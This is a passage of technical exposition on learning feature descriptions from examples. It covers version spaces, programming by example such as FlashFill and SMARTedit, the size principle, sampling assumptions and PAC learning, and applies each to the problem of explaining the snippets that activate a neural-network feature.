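The learners in Gold's model make one guess at a time and keep no record of the other descriptions that still fit. For a researcher with a fixed set of snippets, that record is often more useful than the guess. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed keeping it and called it the "version space", which is the set of all descriptions in the hypothesis class that agree with the examples seen so far. *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) presented a procedure that finds this set from positive and negative examples without backtracking, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy.

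Computer scientists later used version spaces to build software that writes small programs from a user's examples. Many programs usually fit the first few examples, which is much the same problem an explainer has. Designers have tried several methods of choosing among the programs, and some of these methods work only because the user can supply information that activating snippets lack.

### The S and G boundaries

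A version space can be too large to list, so Mitchell's procedure, called candidate elimination, stores only its edges. One description is more general than another if it covers everything that the other covers and something more. The boundary S contains the most specific descriptions that fit the examples, and the boundary G contains the most general ones. A description h belongs to the version space if and only if

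s ≤ h ≤ g for some s in S and some g in G,

where a ≤ b means that b covers everything that a covers.

Mitchell (1997) gives an example with weather rules in lecture slides for a textbook. S contains the single rule "sunny, warm and a strong wind", while G contains the two rules "sunny" and "warm". Three more rules lie between them: "sunny and warm", "sunny with a strong wind" and "warm with a strong wind". The procedure therefore stores three rules to represent six, and the saving grows quickly with the number of attributes.

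At the start, S contains one description that covers nothing, and G contains one that covers everything. When a positive example arrives, the procedure deletes any description in G that fails to cover the example, and replaces each description in S that fails to cover it with the narrowest broader ones that do. When a negative example arrives, the procedure deletes any description in S that covers the example, and replaces each description in G that covers it with the broadest narrower ones that don't, as long as they still cover something in S.

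Positive examples therefore make S more general and can remove descriptions from G, but they never replace a description in G with a narrower one. If every example is positive, G still contains the description that covers everything, no matter how many examples there are.

### Elimination in the "bank" example

The table applies the procedure to a feature that activates only on "bank" in river text. The hypothesis class contains the four usual candidates and "no text", which gives S a starting point. A snippet is undecided if some of the remaining descriptions cover it and others don't.

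| Snippet | Activates? | S | G | Descriptions left | Undecided snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | No text | Any text | 5 | 10,000 |
| Heron on the bank | Yes | "Bank" in river text | Any text | 4 | 9,980 |
| Boat at the far bank | Yes | "Bank" in river text | Any text | 4 | 9,980 |
| Soup recipe | No | "Bank" in river text | "Bank" anywhere; river text | 3 | 660 |
| Bank loan | No | "Bank" in river text | River text | 2 | 480 |
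| Canoe trip without "bank" | No | "Bank" in river text | "Bank" in river text | 1 | 0 |

After the heron snippet, more riverside snippets containing "bank" don't rule out any more descriptions. Under every remaining description, the 20 snippets of this kind activate the feature. There is no snippet that fails to activate it under all of them, because "any text" is still one of the descriptions.

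The soup recipe has neither attribute, so it rules out only "any text". That settles the classification of the 9,320 snippets out of 10,000 that have neither rivers nor "bank" in them. But an explainer would probably not have proposed "any text" anyway, and a second recipe would rule out nothing more. More than nine tenths of this feature's non-activating snippets also have neither attribute, so a researcher who picks one at random will usually get one like the recipe.

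The loan and canoe snippets are far more useful. The loan snippet rules out "bank" anywhere, the canoe snippet rules out river text, and either one rules out "any text", so these two snippets would leave one description even without the recipe. They would also identify any of the other three features. If only the loan snippet activated the feature, the description would be "bank" anywhere; if only the canoe snippet did, it would be river text; and if both did, it would be "any text".

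Positive examples also become more informative once a negative one has lowered G. If the learner has seen the heron and the recipe, and a loan snippet then activates the feature, S rises to "bank" anywhere. River text drops out of G because it doesn't cover the loan snippet, so only "bank" anywhere remains. Without the recipe, "any text" would have remained as well.

A version space can also become empty, which shows that no description in the class is right. This happens with the feature that activates on "bank" in text about rivers and loans but not in text about blood banks. Once a loan snippet has raised S to "bank" anywhere, a non-activating snippet about a blood bank rules out every remaining description.

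A single mislabelled example or a badly chosen threshold can also empty a version space. About a fifth of the tokens that activate the Arabic-script feature at a threshold of zero are not Arabic, and any one of them would eliminate the description "text in Arabic script", which most researchers would want to keep. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2001), in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra*, suggest giving a contradicted hypothesis a small probability instead of deleting it, but leave the details to future work.

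### Descriptions joined by "or"

A feature might activate on the loan and canoe snippets but not on the soup recipe. None of the four candidates fits this pattern, but "'bank' or river text" does, and it covers 680 snippets. We can include it only if we allow "or" in the hypothesis class, which makes the class larger and harder to narrow down.

With two attributes, there are four kinds of snippet. If a description may cover any combination of these kinds, there are 16 possible descriptions. Each labeled snippet of a new kind halves the number of remaining descriptions. The heron snippet leaves eight, and the learner needs a labeled snippet of each of the other three kinds to reduce these to one.

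Far more descriptions fit the examples if "or" can join individual snippets, as it can in unrestricted English. Our corpus then has 2^10,000 possible descriptions, one for every set of snippets. Twenty activating snippets leave 2^9,980 of them. S is a list of the twenty snippets, and G is still "any text". Each non-activating snippet removes only itself from G.

In this class, labelled examples give no information about other snippets. For any snippet the learner hasn't seen, we can pair each remaining description that covers it with one that is identical except for leaving that snippet out. Exactly half of the remaining descriptions therefore cover the snippet, so a majority vote among them can't predict its label. Even with negative examples, the learner can generalise only if we restrict the class or prefer some of its members.

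The choice of restriction matters for features that respond to several unrelated things, such as Bricken and colleagues' neuron with its four kinds of text. If the class has no "or", S must be a single description that covers all four, which may be as broad as "any text". If "or" is unlimited, S lists the snippets without grouping them into four topics. Limiting the number of parts avoids both results, but someone has to choose the limit, and activating snippets alone are not enough to tell whether a four-part description is better than a broader one with fewer parts.

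### Version spaces of programs

In programming by example, a user gives an input and the output they want, and the system looks for a program that turns one into the other. In programming by demonstration, the system also sees the steps in between. Lau and colleagues built SMARTedit, a text editor that works this way. A user carries out a repetitive edit once or twice, and SMARTedit tries to infer a program that will do the rest.

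Mitchell's original version spaces contained only rules for deciding whether an input fits. Lau and colleagues extended them to functions with any kind of output. Suppose the user moves the cursor from row 5, column 1 to row 6, column 1. The new row could be described as "row 6" or "the next row", and the new column as "column 1" or "the same column". These choices combine into four functions, all consistent with the movement, but the user probably has only one in mind.

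SMARTedit keeps one version space for rows and another for columns instead of listing the four combinations. It combines the two spaces only when necessary, an operation Lau and colleagues call a join. If the system can check each part separately, storage grows with the sum of the parts' sizes, not their product. Ten parts with two options each would need 20 entries to represent 1,024 programs.

Their version space algebra has two other operations. A union combines different types of function in one space, such as functions that move the cursor to a certain row and functions that move it to the next occurrence of a word. A transform adapts a general-purpose space to a particular use, for example by turning functions on whole numbers into functions on row numbers. A designer can use these operations to build a space of complete editing programs from very simple spaces.

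Functions also need a different kind of ordering. For searches such as "go to the next 'th'", SMARTedit orders the search strings by whether one is a prefix of another. It can't order the searches by generality, because each gives a single position, and "go to the next 'th'" may give a different position from "go to the next 'the'". The boundaries are the longest and shortest strings that could still be right, and SMARTedit updates them much as candidate elimination updates S and G.

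### What an input-output pair excludes

Suppose a user wants the middle group of digits in a phone number and gives the input "425-706-7709" with the output "706". The input has 12 characters, so it contains 78 stretches of one or more consecutive characters. By choosing one, the user rejects the other 77 and rules out every program that would extract, for example, "425" or "7709" from this input. An activating snippet rules out only one alternative, that the feature is inactive on that snippet.

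This affects which classes a learner can identify, because a program that gives exactly one output for every input can't be too broad. If such a program is wrong, it gives the wrong output for some input, and the correct pair for that input contradicts it. A learner can therefore identify the correct program without negative examples by guessing the first program on a numbered list that fits all the pairs seen so far, as long as a pair for every input eventually arrives.

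We can treat a feature in the same way, as a function that returns "active" or "inactive". A complete stream of pairs would contain every input with its label, which is what Gold called an informant. Positive examples give us less information because we select them by their output and leave out every "inactive" pair. A spreadsheet user doesn't select examples this way and can supply the output for any row.

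Lau and colleagues considered treating programming by demonstration as ordinary classification, with each correct input-output pair as a positive example. They rejected the idea because the learner has to produce an output for a new input rather than judge a proposed one. An explainer's description only has to classify inputs, which is easier, but such a description can be too broad.

Paulo and colleagues recovered some of the missing information by marking the activating tokens in each snippet, so their explainer also had examples of tokens on which the feature was inactive. If "bank" is the only marked word in "a heron stood on the bank of the river", the feature doesn't respond to every word of river text. But the unmarked words all come from activating snippets, and none of them is "bank" in a text about loans, so they don't show whether the feature responds to "bank" only in river text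 or in any text.

### How FlashFill finds programs

FlashFill, the best-known system for programming by example, came out of a study of spreadsheet help forums. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, noticed that people asking for help usually described what they wanted with a few examples. In one exchange, an expert wrote a program that took the 12 characters after the first closing bracket. It worked on the first row but failed on the second, which had no bracket. The expert's next program failed on the third row, and the user was satisfied only by one that looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens. Gulwani wanted software to take over the expert's role. Microsoft released FlashFill in Excel 2013 (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*).

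For each example, FlashFill finds every program in its language that turns the input into the output. If the input is "(425)-706-7709" and the output is "425-706-7709", there are 2,048 ways to cut the output's 12 characters into consecutive pieces, and a program could copy each piece from the input or type it as a constant. These cuts use only 78 different pieces, so FlashFill finds the possible sources of each piece once and stores them in a network that links the positions in the output. Every path through the network is a program. The number of programs represented can reach 10^30, according to Mayer and colleagues.

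The system then intersects the sets for the different examples, which eliminates every program that fails on at least one example. Sometimes no program is left, because a column can contain several formats. In one of Gulwani's examples, the dates are written with slashes, dots or hyphens, and the month's position varies. The program then needs a separate case for each format and a condition for choosing between them, such as whether the date contains a slash.

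The problem of "or" arises here too. Gulwani points out that a separate case for every example would always fit but would not generalize, while a single case for all the examples might leave no program that fits. FlashFill therefore starts with one case per example and merges cases as long as some program fits every example in the merged case, aiming for as few cases as possible.

The same method can expose typing errors. In one test, a user turned first and last names into entries such as "Otis, D." but misspelled "Kimberly" in the output. FlashFill grouped the correct rows together and put the misspelled one in a separate case. It found no condition on the input that separated this row from the others, so it reported a probable mistake and suggested "Kimberly, J."

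A similar method can't separate the meanings of a neuron that has several if we only have its activating snippets. It would look for the smallest number of groups that each have a description, and that number is always one, because "any text" describes every snippet. FlashFill avoids this problem because each input-output pair excludes so many programs. A single program for several formats has to produce the right output for all of them, which is much harder than just matching them.

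### Two programs that fit the same examples

Even so, many programs remain. Gulwani lists several that extract "706" from "425-706-7709". One takes the second number, and another takes the second-to-last alphanumeric token (an unbroken run of letters or digits). The table applies them to three phone numbers.

| Input | Second number | Second-last alphanumeric token |
|---|---|---|
| 425-706-7709 | 706 | 706 |
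| 510-220-5586 | 220 | 220 |
| 1-425-706-7709 | 425 | 706 |

The two programs agree on every example with three groups of digits, however many the user provides. They disagree when a number starts with the country code 1. A third program on Gulwani's list takes everything between the first and last hyphens, so it returns "425-706" for a number that starts with "1-425-706-". A user who wants the three digits before the final group can give "706" as the output for that number, which eliminates both the second-number program and the hyphen program.

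The phone numbers without a country code are like the riverside snippets. Each new one is a correct example, but the remaining programs already agree on numbers without a country code, so it doesn't narrow them down. An input-output pair rules out every program that gives a different output for that input, but it doesn't distinguish between programs that differ only on other formats.

### Ranking the programs that remain

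FlashFill fills the column with the output of its top-ranked program. Gulwani bases the ranking on the idea that the simplest explanation is usually correct. Programs that join fewer pieces rank higher. Programs that copy text from the input rank above those that insert it as a constant, because constant text in the output is unlikely to also occur in the input. Patterns that match a larger class of characters rank above those that match a smaller one. Gulwani says some of these choices are subjective but work well in practice.

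On more than 100 tasks from help forums and Microsoft's Excel team, FlashFill took less than a tenth of a second on average. A user who gave an example of each format at the start typically needed one round. The hardest task took four rounds, and no task needed more than ten examples.

SMARTedit ranks its guesses by probability, and an example from Lau and colleagues shows how this ranking can go wrong. A user wants to delete the comments from a web page and demonstrates the task on the first comment, which comes just after the word "sample". The demonstration could mean moving the cursor to row 4 and column 21, forward by 42 characters, to just after "ample", or to the four characters that open a comment. Lau and colleagues had decided that search strings of five characters were the most likely, so SMARTedit ranked "ample" above the opening characters and moved the cursor to the end of "example"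 in the next paragraph. It gave this move a probability of 36%, compared with 26% for the right one. When the user chose the right move, SMARTedit discarded the programs that searched for "ample". At the third comment, it made the correct move, to which it assigned a probability of 93%.

The user corrected this mistake easily because it was visible, but other mistakes are harder to notice. Gulwani's colleague Ben Zorn wanted to count visits to web pages in a directory called "pictures", and gave examples in which the output was the number of visits for those pages and zero for all others. FlashFill's language had no way to refer to the word "pictures" unless someone added it. The system still produced the correct outputs because every address in that directory had six slashes and no other address did. A page stored one level higher, with only five slashes, would have received a zero.

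Zorn's examples included cases on both sides of the condition, but the resulting rule still did not hold in general. The number of slashes and the word "pictures" always went together in them. To separate the two, Zorn would have needed an address with one property and not the other, just as a researcher needs a snippet about loans or canoes to separate the word "bank" from the topic of rivers.

### Inputs on which programs disagree

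A system can rely less on its ranking if it looks for such inputs and asks about them. In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) used this approach to write short programs without loops. As Mayer and colleagues explain, the system finds a distinguishing input, on which two programs that fit all the examples give different results. The correct output rules out at least one of them. The system can repeat this until all the remaining programs behave the same way.

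One application was to work out what deliberately obscured code, such as malware, does. An analyst can run the obscured program on any input to get the correct output. Similarly, a researcher studying a feature can run the network on any snippet to get the feature's value.

Mayer and colleagues adapted the idea for people who extract data from text. Their system runs its learned programs on the user's data, finds places where the results differ, and asks the user which result is right. This improves on inventing inputs for a pair of programs because the questions concern data the user cares about and one answer can eliminate many programs at once. The group also built a tool that lets users browse the possible programs, paraphrased in English. In a user study, both tools significantly reduced errors without slowing the work. Participants slightly preferred the questions, although earlier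 users had asked to see the programs.

Mayer and colleagues had good reason to worry about unnoticed errors. They quote John Walkenbach, who wrote textbooks on Excel and warned about FlashFill. He expected most of the extracted data to be fine but thought there might be exceptions that users would miss unless they checked the results very carefully.

Data extraction resembles describing a feature more than FlashFill's usual tasks do, because the program selects a set of passages. A program that selects too many can still include every passage the user has highlighted. Mayer and colleagues therefore let users click on a passage the program wrongly selected, which gives the system a negative example.

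The number of questions depends on what the program is for. Gulwani's version highlights each row for which the remaining programs give different outputs, and the user can stop when no highlighted rows are left. The programs may still differ on other inputs, but this doesn't matter if the spreadsheet contains none of them. Someone who wants to reuse the program needs more questions, so Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012), in *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, suggest creating a distinguishing input that isn't in the spreadsheet. Researchers likewise usually want a feature description that tells them how the network will behave on text outside the corpus, so two descriptions that agree on all 10,000 snippets may still need a newly written snippet to separate them.

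### Counterexamples to a single candidate

Counterexample-guided synthesis tests one candidate program at a time against a precise statement of what the program should do, whereas a distinguishing input is one on which two candidates disagree. Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) illustrate the method in lecture slides with a program that should return the largest number in a list. A synthesizer proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and a verifier searches for a list on which the program gives the wrong answer. If the verifier finds one, it adds the list and the correct answer to the examples, and the synthesizer tries again.

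The counterexample can be even more informative if the synthesizer knows how the verifier chose it. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* that a verifier might always return the smallest counterexample. The synthesizer can then rule out every program that would have led to a smaller counterexample if it were the correct one.

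The same reasoning works for a numbered corpus. Suppose someone checks a description against the feature's recorded values in order, starting at snippet 1, and finds the first disagreement at snippet 700, so the description is right about the first 699 snippets. If the explainer is told that this is the first disagreement, it can reject every alternative that differs from the description on any of those 699 snippets, as well as every alternative that makes the same mistake on snippet 700. If the counterexample had been picked at random, the explainer could reject only the alternatives that make the same mistake on that snippet.

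A learned feature has no formal specification, so a search like this can't prove that a description is right for all inputs. The search can still find errors of both kinds, provided it includes non-activating snippets.

### Ranking without non-activating examples

An explainer given only activating snippets has to choose between descriptions without a user to correct it or an input that distinguishes them. A language model has no stated rule for ranking the descriptions. It writes one that its training has made likely, given the snippets and the prompt. This amounts to a ranking, but nobody can inspect it as we can inspect Gulwani's rules.

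FlashFill's preference for general patterns would be a bad rule for such an explainer. In a spreadsheet, a pattern that is too general usually produces a wrong output that the user can see. With only activating snippets, preferring the most general pattern always gives "any text", while preferring the most specific gives "bank" in river text or a bare list of snippets. A useful ranking has to favour something in between, but the snippets alone don't determine how general it should be. An assumption about how the snippets were sampled may justify preferring patterns that match fewer texts. Otherwise, the ranking depends on background knowledge about what features tend to be like.

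Such knowledge can be valuable. Suppose that 70% of the features whose strongest snippets are riverside scenes with the word "bank" respond to the word anywhere. An explainer that always answers 'the word "bank" anywhere' will be right 70% of the time, and no other answer based on the snippets would do better. But it will be wrong about the other 30%, and nothing in their snippets shows that they are different. If asked for its confidence, the explainer might at best give 70% for every feature in the group.

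Gulwani could check FlashFill's ranking against tasks for which people knew the right outputs, but learned features come without correct descriptions to check against. To find out how often features of this sort respond to "bank" outside river text, a researcher would have to look at their values on other snippets, including ones that turn out to be non-activating. With a good ranking, researchers can therefore reuse what they learned from the non-activating inputs of other features, which may save work when there are millions of features to describe.

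Unlabelled inputs, those with no correct output provided, can improve a ranking too. Gulwani and colleagues suggest lowering a program's rank if it gives no output on a new row, or an output that looks unlike the examples. For features, the most useful information of this kind may be how often the feature activates. Suppose the explainer has seen only twenty of the snippets that activate the feature, but is also given the total, which is 200 snippets, or 2% of the corpus. Of the four candidates, only the candidate "bank" anywhere matches 200 snippets.

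The explainer has still not seen a non-activating snippet, but it can work out from the percentage how many there are. The percentage helps it choose between candidate descriptions only if they cover different numbers of snippets. Suppose 200 of the river snippets mention an animal or a boat, including all twenty that the explainer has seen. "River text that mentions an animal or a boat" then fits the snippets and the percentage as well as "bank" anywhere. To choose between these descriptions, the researcher would need the feature's value on a snippet that only one of them covers, such as one about a bank loan.

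## What sampling assumptions add to positive examples

A version space contains every description that fits the examples, however unlikely the examples would be if that description were correct. This leaves out useful information when the examples are a random sample. Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" in any context, and 20 of its 200 activating snippets are about rivers. Three snippets drawn at random from the 200 would all be about rivers only about one time in a thousand. If we draw three and they are all about rivers, we have good reason to doubt that the feature responds to "bank" in any context, even though all three snippets fit that description.

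Positive examples can therefore be evidence against a broad description even when they all fit it. But this depends on the sampling method, and explainers often receive samples that don't justify the inference.

### The size principle

Suppose each example is an independent random draw from the snippets that activate the feature, and the same snippet can come up twice. If a description h is correct and covers |h| snippets, each of them has a probability of 1/|h| on every draw. The likelihood of a particular sequence of n examples is then

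P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h covers them all, and zero if it doesn't. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, call this the size principle. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a description after the examples is proportional to this likelihood multiplied by its prior probability, which is the probability we gave it beforehand.

A riverside snippet containing "bank" has a likelihood of 1/20 under the narrowest of our four descriptions, and 1/200, 1/500 and 1/10,000 under the others. With equal priors, we get each description's probability after one example by dividing its likelihood by the sum of all four. For three such examples, we cube each likelihood and divide by the sum of the cubes.

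| Description | Snippets covered | Before any example | After one | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bank" in river text | 20 | 25% | 87.6% | 99.9% |
| "Bank" anywhere | 200 | 25% | 8.8% | 0.1% |
| River text | 500 | 25% | 3.5% | 0.006% |
| Any text | 10,000 | 25% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |

Each riverside example multiplies by ten the odds of the narrowest description over "bank" anywhere. Someone who initially thought "bank" anywhere was a thousand times more likely would be undecided after three examples and favour the narrowest description after four.

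The size principle favours the smallest description that fits, so on its own it would select a bare list of the snippets. A list of three different snippets has a likelihood almost 300 times that of "bank" in river text. The prior has to prevent this, and Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner with equal priors for every possible set of objects would never generalize. Our corpus has about 167 billion possible sets of three snippets. If all these lists together get the same prior probability as "bank" in river text, any one list gets such a small share that it ends up much less probable than that description, despite its higher likelihood.

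The principle also helps little with narrow exceptions. Suppose one hypothesis is "bank" anywhere, which covers 200 snippets, and another leaves out one of those snippets. Each draw multiplies the odds in favour of the exception by 200/199, as long as the omitted snippet isn't drawn. Starting from even odds, reaching 20 to 1 would take 598 draws, about three times the number of snippets containing the word.

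The sizes also depend on the corpus. In a collection of nature writing, "bank" might occur in 25 snippets, 20 of them about rivers. Each riverside draw would then multiply the odds by 1.25 instead of ten, and three draws would multiply them by only about two.

### Strong and weak sampling

Psychologists use the term "strong sampling" for random draws from the correct set. In weak sampling, someone chooses examples without regard to the set and then checks whether they belong to it. The fifty riverside sentences in the earlier example are closer to weak sampling, because a language model wrote them before anyone knew the feature's values and would have written the same sentences whichever description was correct.

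With weak sampling, an example is equally likely under every description that covers it. If we pick snippets at random from the whole corpus, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming up, whatever the feature responds to. A snippet that activates the feature rules out the descriptions that don't cover it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. After three riverside snippets, our four descriptions each still have a probability of 25%.

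Someone who picks snippets this way will also find non-activating ones, which can rule out broad descriptions directly. Suppose a program discards these and continues until it has three activating snippets. This is strong sampling, because every activating snippet had the same chance of being among the three. If the feature responded to "bank" in any context, the program would very probably have kept a snippet about a loan or an overdraft. The absence of such a snippet is evidence against that broad description only because the program could have picked one.

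### Learning a word from three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people draw this inference when they learn words. If a speaker of an unknown language calls a Dalmatian a "fep", the word could mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. Two more Dalmatians called "feps" fit all three meanings, but seeing only Dalmatians would be a suspicious coincidence if the word meant "dog".

In the first experiment, 22 students helped a puppet who spoke a different language. They saw one or three labelled photographs and picked out the other objects with the same name from a set of 24. For the Dalmatian, the set contained two other Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals and 16 vegetables and vehicles. The students did the same with peppers and trucks. A second experiment tested 36 children aged three and four, using toys.

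In these experiments, the children who saw three examples also heard the word three times, so repetition might explain their choices. In a third experiment, with another 36 children, the experimenter named a single object three times for one group and three different objects once each for the other group. The experimenter also asked about ten objects one by one, so that reluctance to pick many toys would not affect the results. The table shows how often participants extended the word to each kind of object, averaged over animals, vegetables and vehicles.

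| Participants | Examples | Same subtype (other Dalmatians) | Same basic kind (other dogs) | Same broad class (other animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three of one subtype | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, toys | One | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, toys | Three of one subtype | 83% | 13% | 3% |
| Children, naming equalized | One | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, naming equalized | Three of one subtype | 94% | 6% | 0% |

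In all three experiments, extra examples of the same subtype, such as Dalmatians, made people much less willing to extend the word to the basic kind, such as dogs. More varied examples had the opposite effect. Adults extended the word to other dogs 91% of the time after seeing three different kinds of dog, and to other animals 87% of the time after seeing three different animals. A learner that only eliminates contradicted meanings could also choose more widely after three different animals, but it would not choose more narrowly after three Dalmatians.

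### Which assumption people make

Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson reported in 2011 that Xu and Tenenbaum's effect reversed when participants saw the examples one after another instead of together. They attributed the original result to side-by-side comparison, which makes shared details easier to remember. In *Still Suspicious*, Lewis and Frank (2018) ran 12 experiments with 50 participants each to find out which differences between the studies mattered. Exact repeats of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure gave large effects of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a repeat of the 2011 procedure gave a reversal of 0.43 standard deviations.

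Only the order of the trials reliably predicted the size of the effect. The effect disappeared or reversed when participants did the three-example trials first. Lewis and Frank suggest that these participants remembered the earlier examples when they reached the single-example trials, and so didn't treat the single example as the only one they had.

Caplan (2025), in *Word learning as category formation*, reanalysed these data. In the first block of trials, before participants had got used to the task, they generalized more narrowly from three examples than from one, and more broadly from examples shown in sequence than from the same examples shown side by side. The size principle doesn't predict this effect of timing. It does predict that six Dalmatians should count far more heavily than three, but the 2011 study found no significant difference. Caplan proposes a model in which learners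 build a category from whichever properties they notice, without comparing the probabilities of different meanings. So people may arrive at the narrow meaning without calculating anything like (1/|h|)ⁿ.

People also differ in how much they read into a sample. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, give the example of someone who tries four beers, all with an alcohol content of about 4.6%. Under strong sampling, this is good evidence that beers in general are between 4% and 5%. But two of the drinks were the same brand and all were Australian, so they are not four independent draws, and a Belgian beer may have 8.5%. Navarro and colleagues therefore let each example be a strong sample with probability θ and a weak one otherwise:

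P(example | h) = (1 − θ)/|X| + θ/|h|

where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Most participants in their two experiments behaved as if θ lay somewhere between 0 and 1, with large differences from person to person. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the instructions made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently.

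Snippets can have the same problem as the beers, for instance if several come from copies of the same web page. But even a small θ favours narrow descriptions quite strongly. With θ at 1% in our corpus, each riverside snippet multiplies the odds against the description "'bank' anywhere" by about four.

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, showed different people the same sample and changed only the explanation of where it came from. Participants saw 20 small birds, all with the fictitious property "plaxium blood". Some learned that the scientists had only had time to examine small birds. Others learned that the sample included only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood. In all four experiments, the screening explanation made people less willing to extend the property to other animals. If mammals or large birds had plaxium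 blood, the screening should have found some, but scientists who examined only small birds would have missed them. As the researchers had predicted, the explanation mattered less when participants also saw five other animals without plaxium blood.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

A set of top-activating snippets resembles the result of a screening test in that every snippet activates the feature, but the selection also excludes most of the snippets that activate it more weakly. Suppose the earlier feature, which responds to "bank" anywhere but whose twenty strongest snippets are all riverside scenes, has a value of 10 on those snippets and 1 on the others. After three snippets, an explainer that treats the top twenty as random draws will assign 99.9% probability to the feature being for "bank" in river text. After all twenty, it will put the odds against the correct description,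 "bank" anywhere, at 10²⁰ to 1.

Hayes and colleagues represent this kind of censoring with a survivor function S, which is 1 for an observation that can reach the learner and 0 for one that can't. The learner then treats the examples as random draws from the surviving observations that a description covers. In our case only the 20 riverside snippets survive, and the descriptions "'bank' in river text" and "'bank' anywhere" both cover all 20. Each snippet has a likelihood of 1/20 under both descriptions, so the examples don't favour either one.

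This calculation assumes that a feature for "bank" anywhere would be strongest on riverside text. Suppose instead that this is true of only one in four such features. If the feature responds only to "bank" in river text, the top twenty are certain to be these snippets. If it responds to "bank" anywhere, the chance is one in four. Together, the twenty snippets therefore multiply the odds in favor of the narrow description by four, which raises its probability to 80% if the two descriptions were equally likely at the start. The one-in-four figure has to come from other features' values, as does the background knowledge behind a good ranking.

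A random sample from all the activating snippets would avoid the problem. Five draws would all be about rivers only once in 100,000 times, and a single loan snippet is enough to rule out the narrow description. Taking a few examples from each quarter of the feature's range would also work here, since the lowest quarter would contain only snippets that aren't about rivers. This sample isn't uniform, so we can't apply the size principle to it directly, but it can still show the explainer that the narrow description is wrong.

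### Probably approximately correct descriptions

Random sampling can also give guarantees that don't require a prior. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a criterion now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives a limited number of random examples and must, with high probability, produce a hypothesis with a small error. This criterion is closer than Gold's to what researchers want from a description. PAC learners usually receive positive and negative examples, but for some classes the positive ones are enough.

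The standard illustration is learning a rectangle. Suppose a feature activates when a snippet mentions a year within one range and its length falls within another. If we plot snippets by year and length, the activating ones fall inside a rectangle. The learner guesses the tightest rectangle around its examples. All the examples lie inside the true rectangle, so the guess does too. It therefore never overgeneralizes, but it can miss activating snippets near the true rectangle's edges.

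To find out how many it misses, we mark a strip along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the activating snippets. If every strip contains at least one example, the guess reaches into all four strips. Whatever it misses then lies within them and makes up at most a share ε of the activating snippets. The probability that n random examples all avoid a given strip is (1 − ε/4)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn/4). The probability that at least one of the four strips is empty is therefore at most 4e^(−εn/4). This is no more than δ if

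n ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

With 176 activating examples, recall is at least 90% with a probability of at least 95% (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05). Recall of at least 99% with the same probability takes at most 1,753 examples. If the feature depended on ten measurements instead of two, there would be twenty edges, and 90% recall would take at most 1,199 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case.

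The guarantee holds only for snippets from the same source as the examples. If the examples are a random sample of the strongest activations, the learner can have 90% recall on strong activations while missing nearly all the weak ones.

### Classes closed under intersection

The method relies on a single tightest rectangle always existing. It does exist, because the overlap of two rectangles is a rectangle, and so is the overlap of all the rectangles that contain the examples. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* defines the closure of a set of positive examples as the inputs covered by every hypothesis that fits those examples. If a hypothesis class is closed under intersection, the closure is always a member of the class, and the closure algorithm guesses it. The correct hypothesis is one of those that fit the examples, so the closure can't extend beyond it.

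Our four "bank" descriptions have this property, which is why the smallest one that fit was always unique. If we remove the description *"bank" in river text*, a learner that has seen only the heron snippet must choose between *"bank" anywhere* and *river text*. Neither contains the other, so whichever it chooses may cover hundreds of snippets that don't activate the feature.

Allowing "or" causes a similar problem. If a description can combine up to two rectangles, three scattered examples have no unique tightest fit, because the learner has to decide which two belong together. Allowing any number of rectangles makes the class closed under intersection again, but the closure of the examples is then just a list of them, as with unlimited "or" in a version space.

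For a finite class of N descriptions, we can find a sufficient number of examples without any geometry. A description with a recall below 1 − ε fits all n random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, and there are at most N such descriptions. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every description that fits the examples has a recall of at least 1 − ε if

n ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).

With the same ε and δ as before, the formula gives 44 examples for the four "bank" descriptions. There are about 10¹²⁰ English descriptions of up to thirty words from a 10,000-word vocabulary, and for these the formula gives about 2,800 examples. That is many more than an explainer normally sees, but collecting them would be manageable for most features. However, this class isn't closed under intersection, because joining two thirty-word descriptions with "and" takes more than thirty words, so the formula guarantees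 high recall but not precision.

The closure algorithm is as sensitive to stray examples as a version space is. A random sample of 40 tokens that activate the Arabic-script feature at a threshold of zero has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing only Arabic ones, so the algorithm would almost always choose too broad a description. A Bayesian learner can allow for a small proportion of strays, but this requires an estimate of how common they are. Keeping only strong activations avoids most strays but risks the bias described above.

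### Positive and unlabelled examples

Someone with a published list of activating snippets may also have the corpus they came from, but not the feature's values on it. Most of the other snippets in the corpus don't activate the feature, but some do, and those aren't labelled. Specialized biological databases have the same limitation, since they list proteins of a certain type but not the proteins that biologists have ruled out. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to learn from such data if the labelled positives are a random selection of all the positives.

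Let y = 1 mean that an input x is positive and s = 1 that it has a label. Only positives have labels. Elkan and Noto assume that every positive has the same probability c of getting one, whatever its other characteristics. They call this assumption "selected completely at random". An input has a label only if it is positive and someone selected it, so

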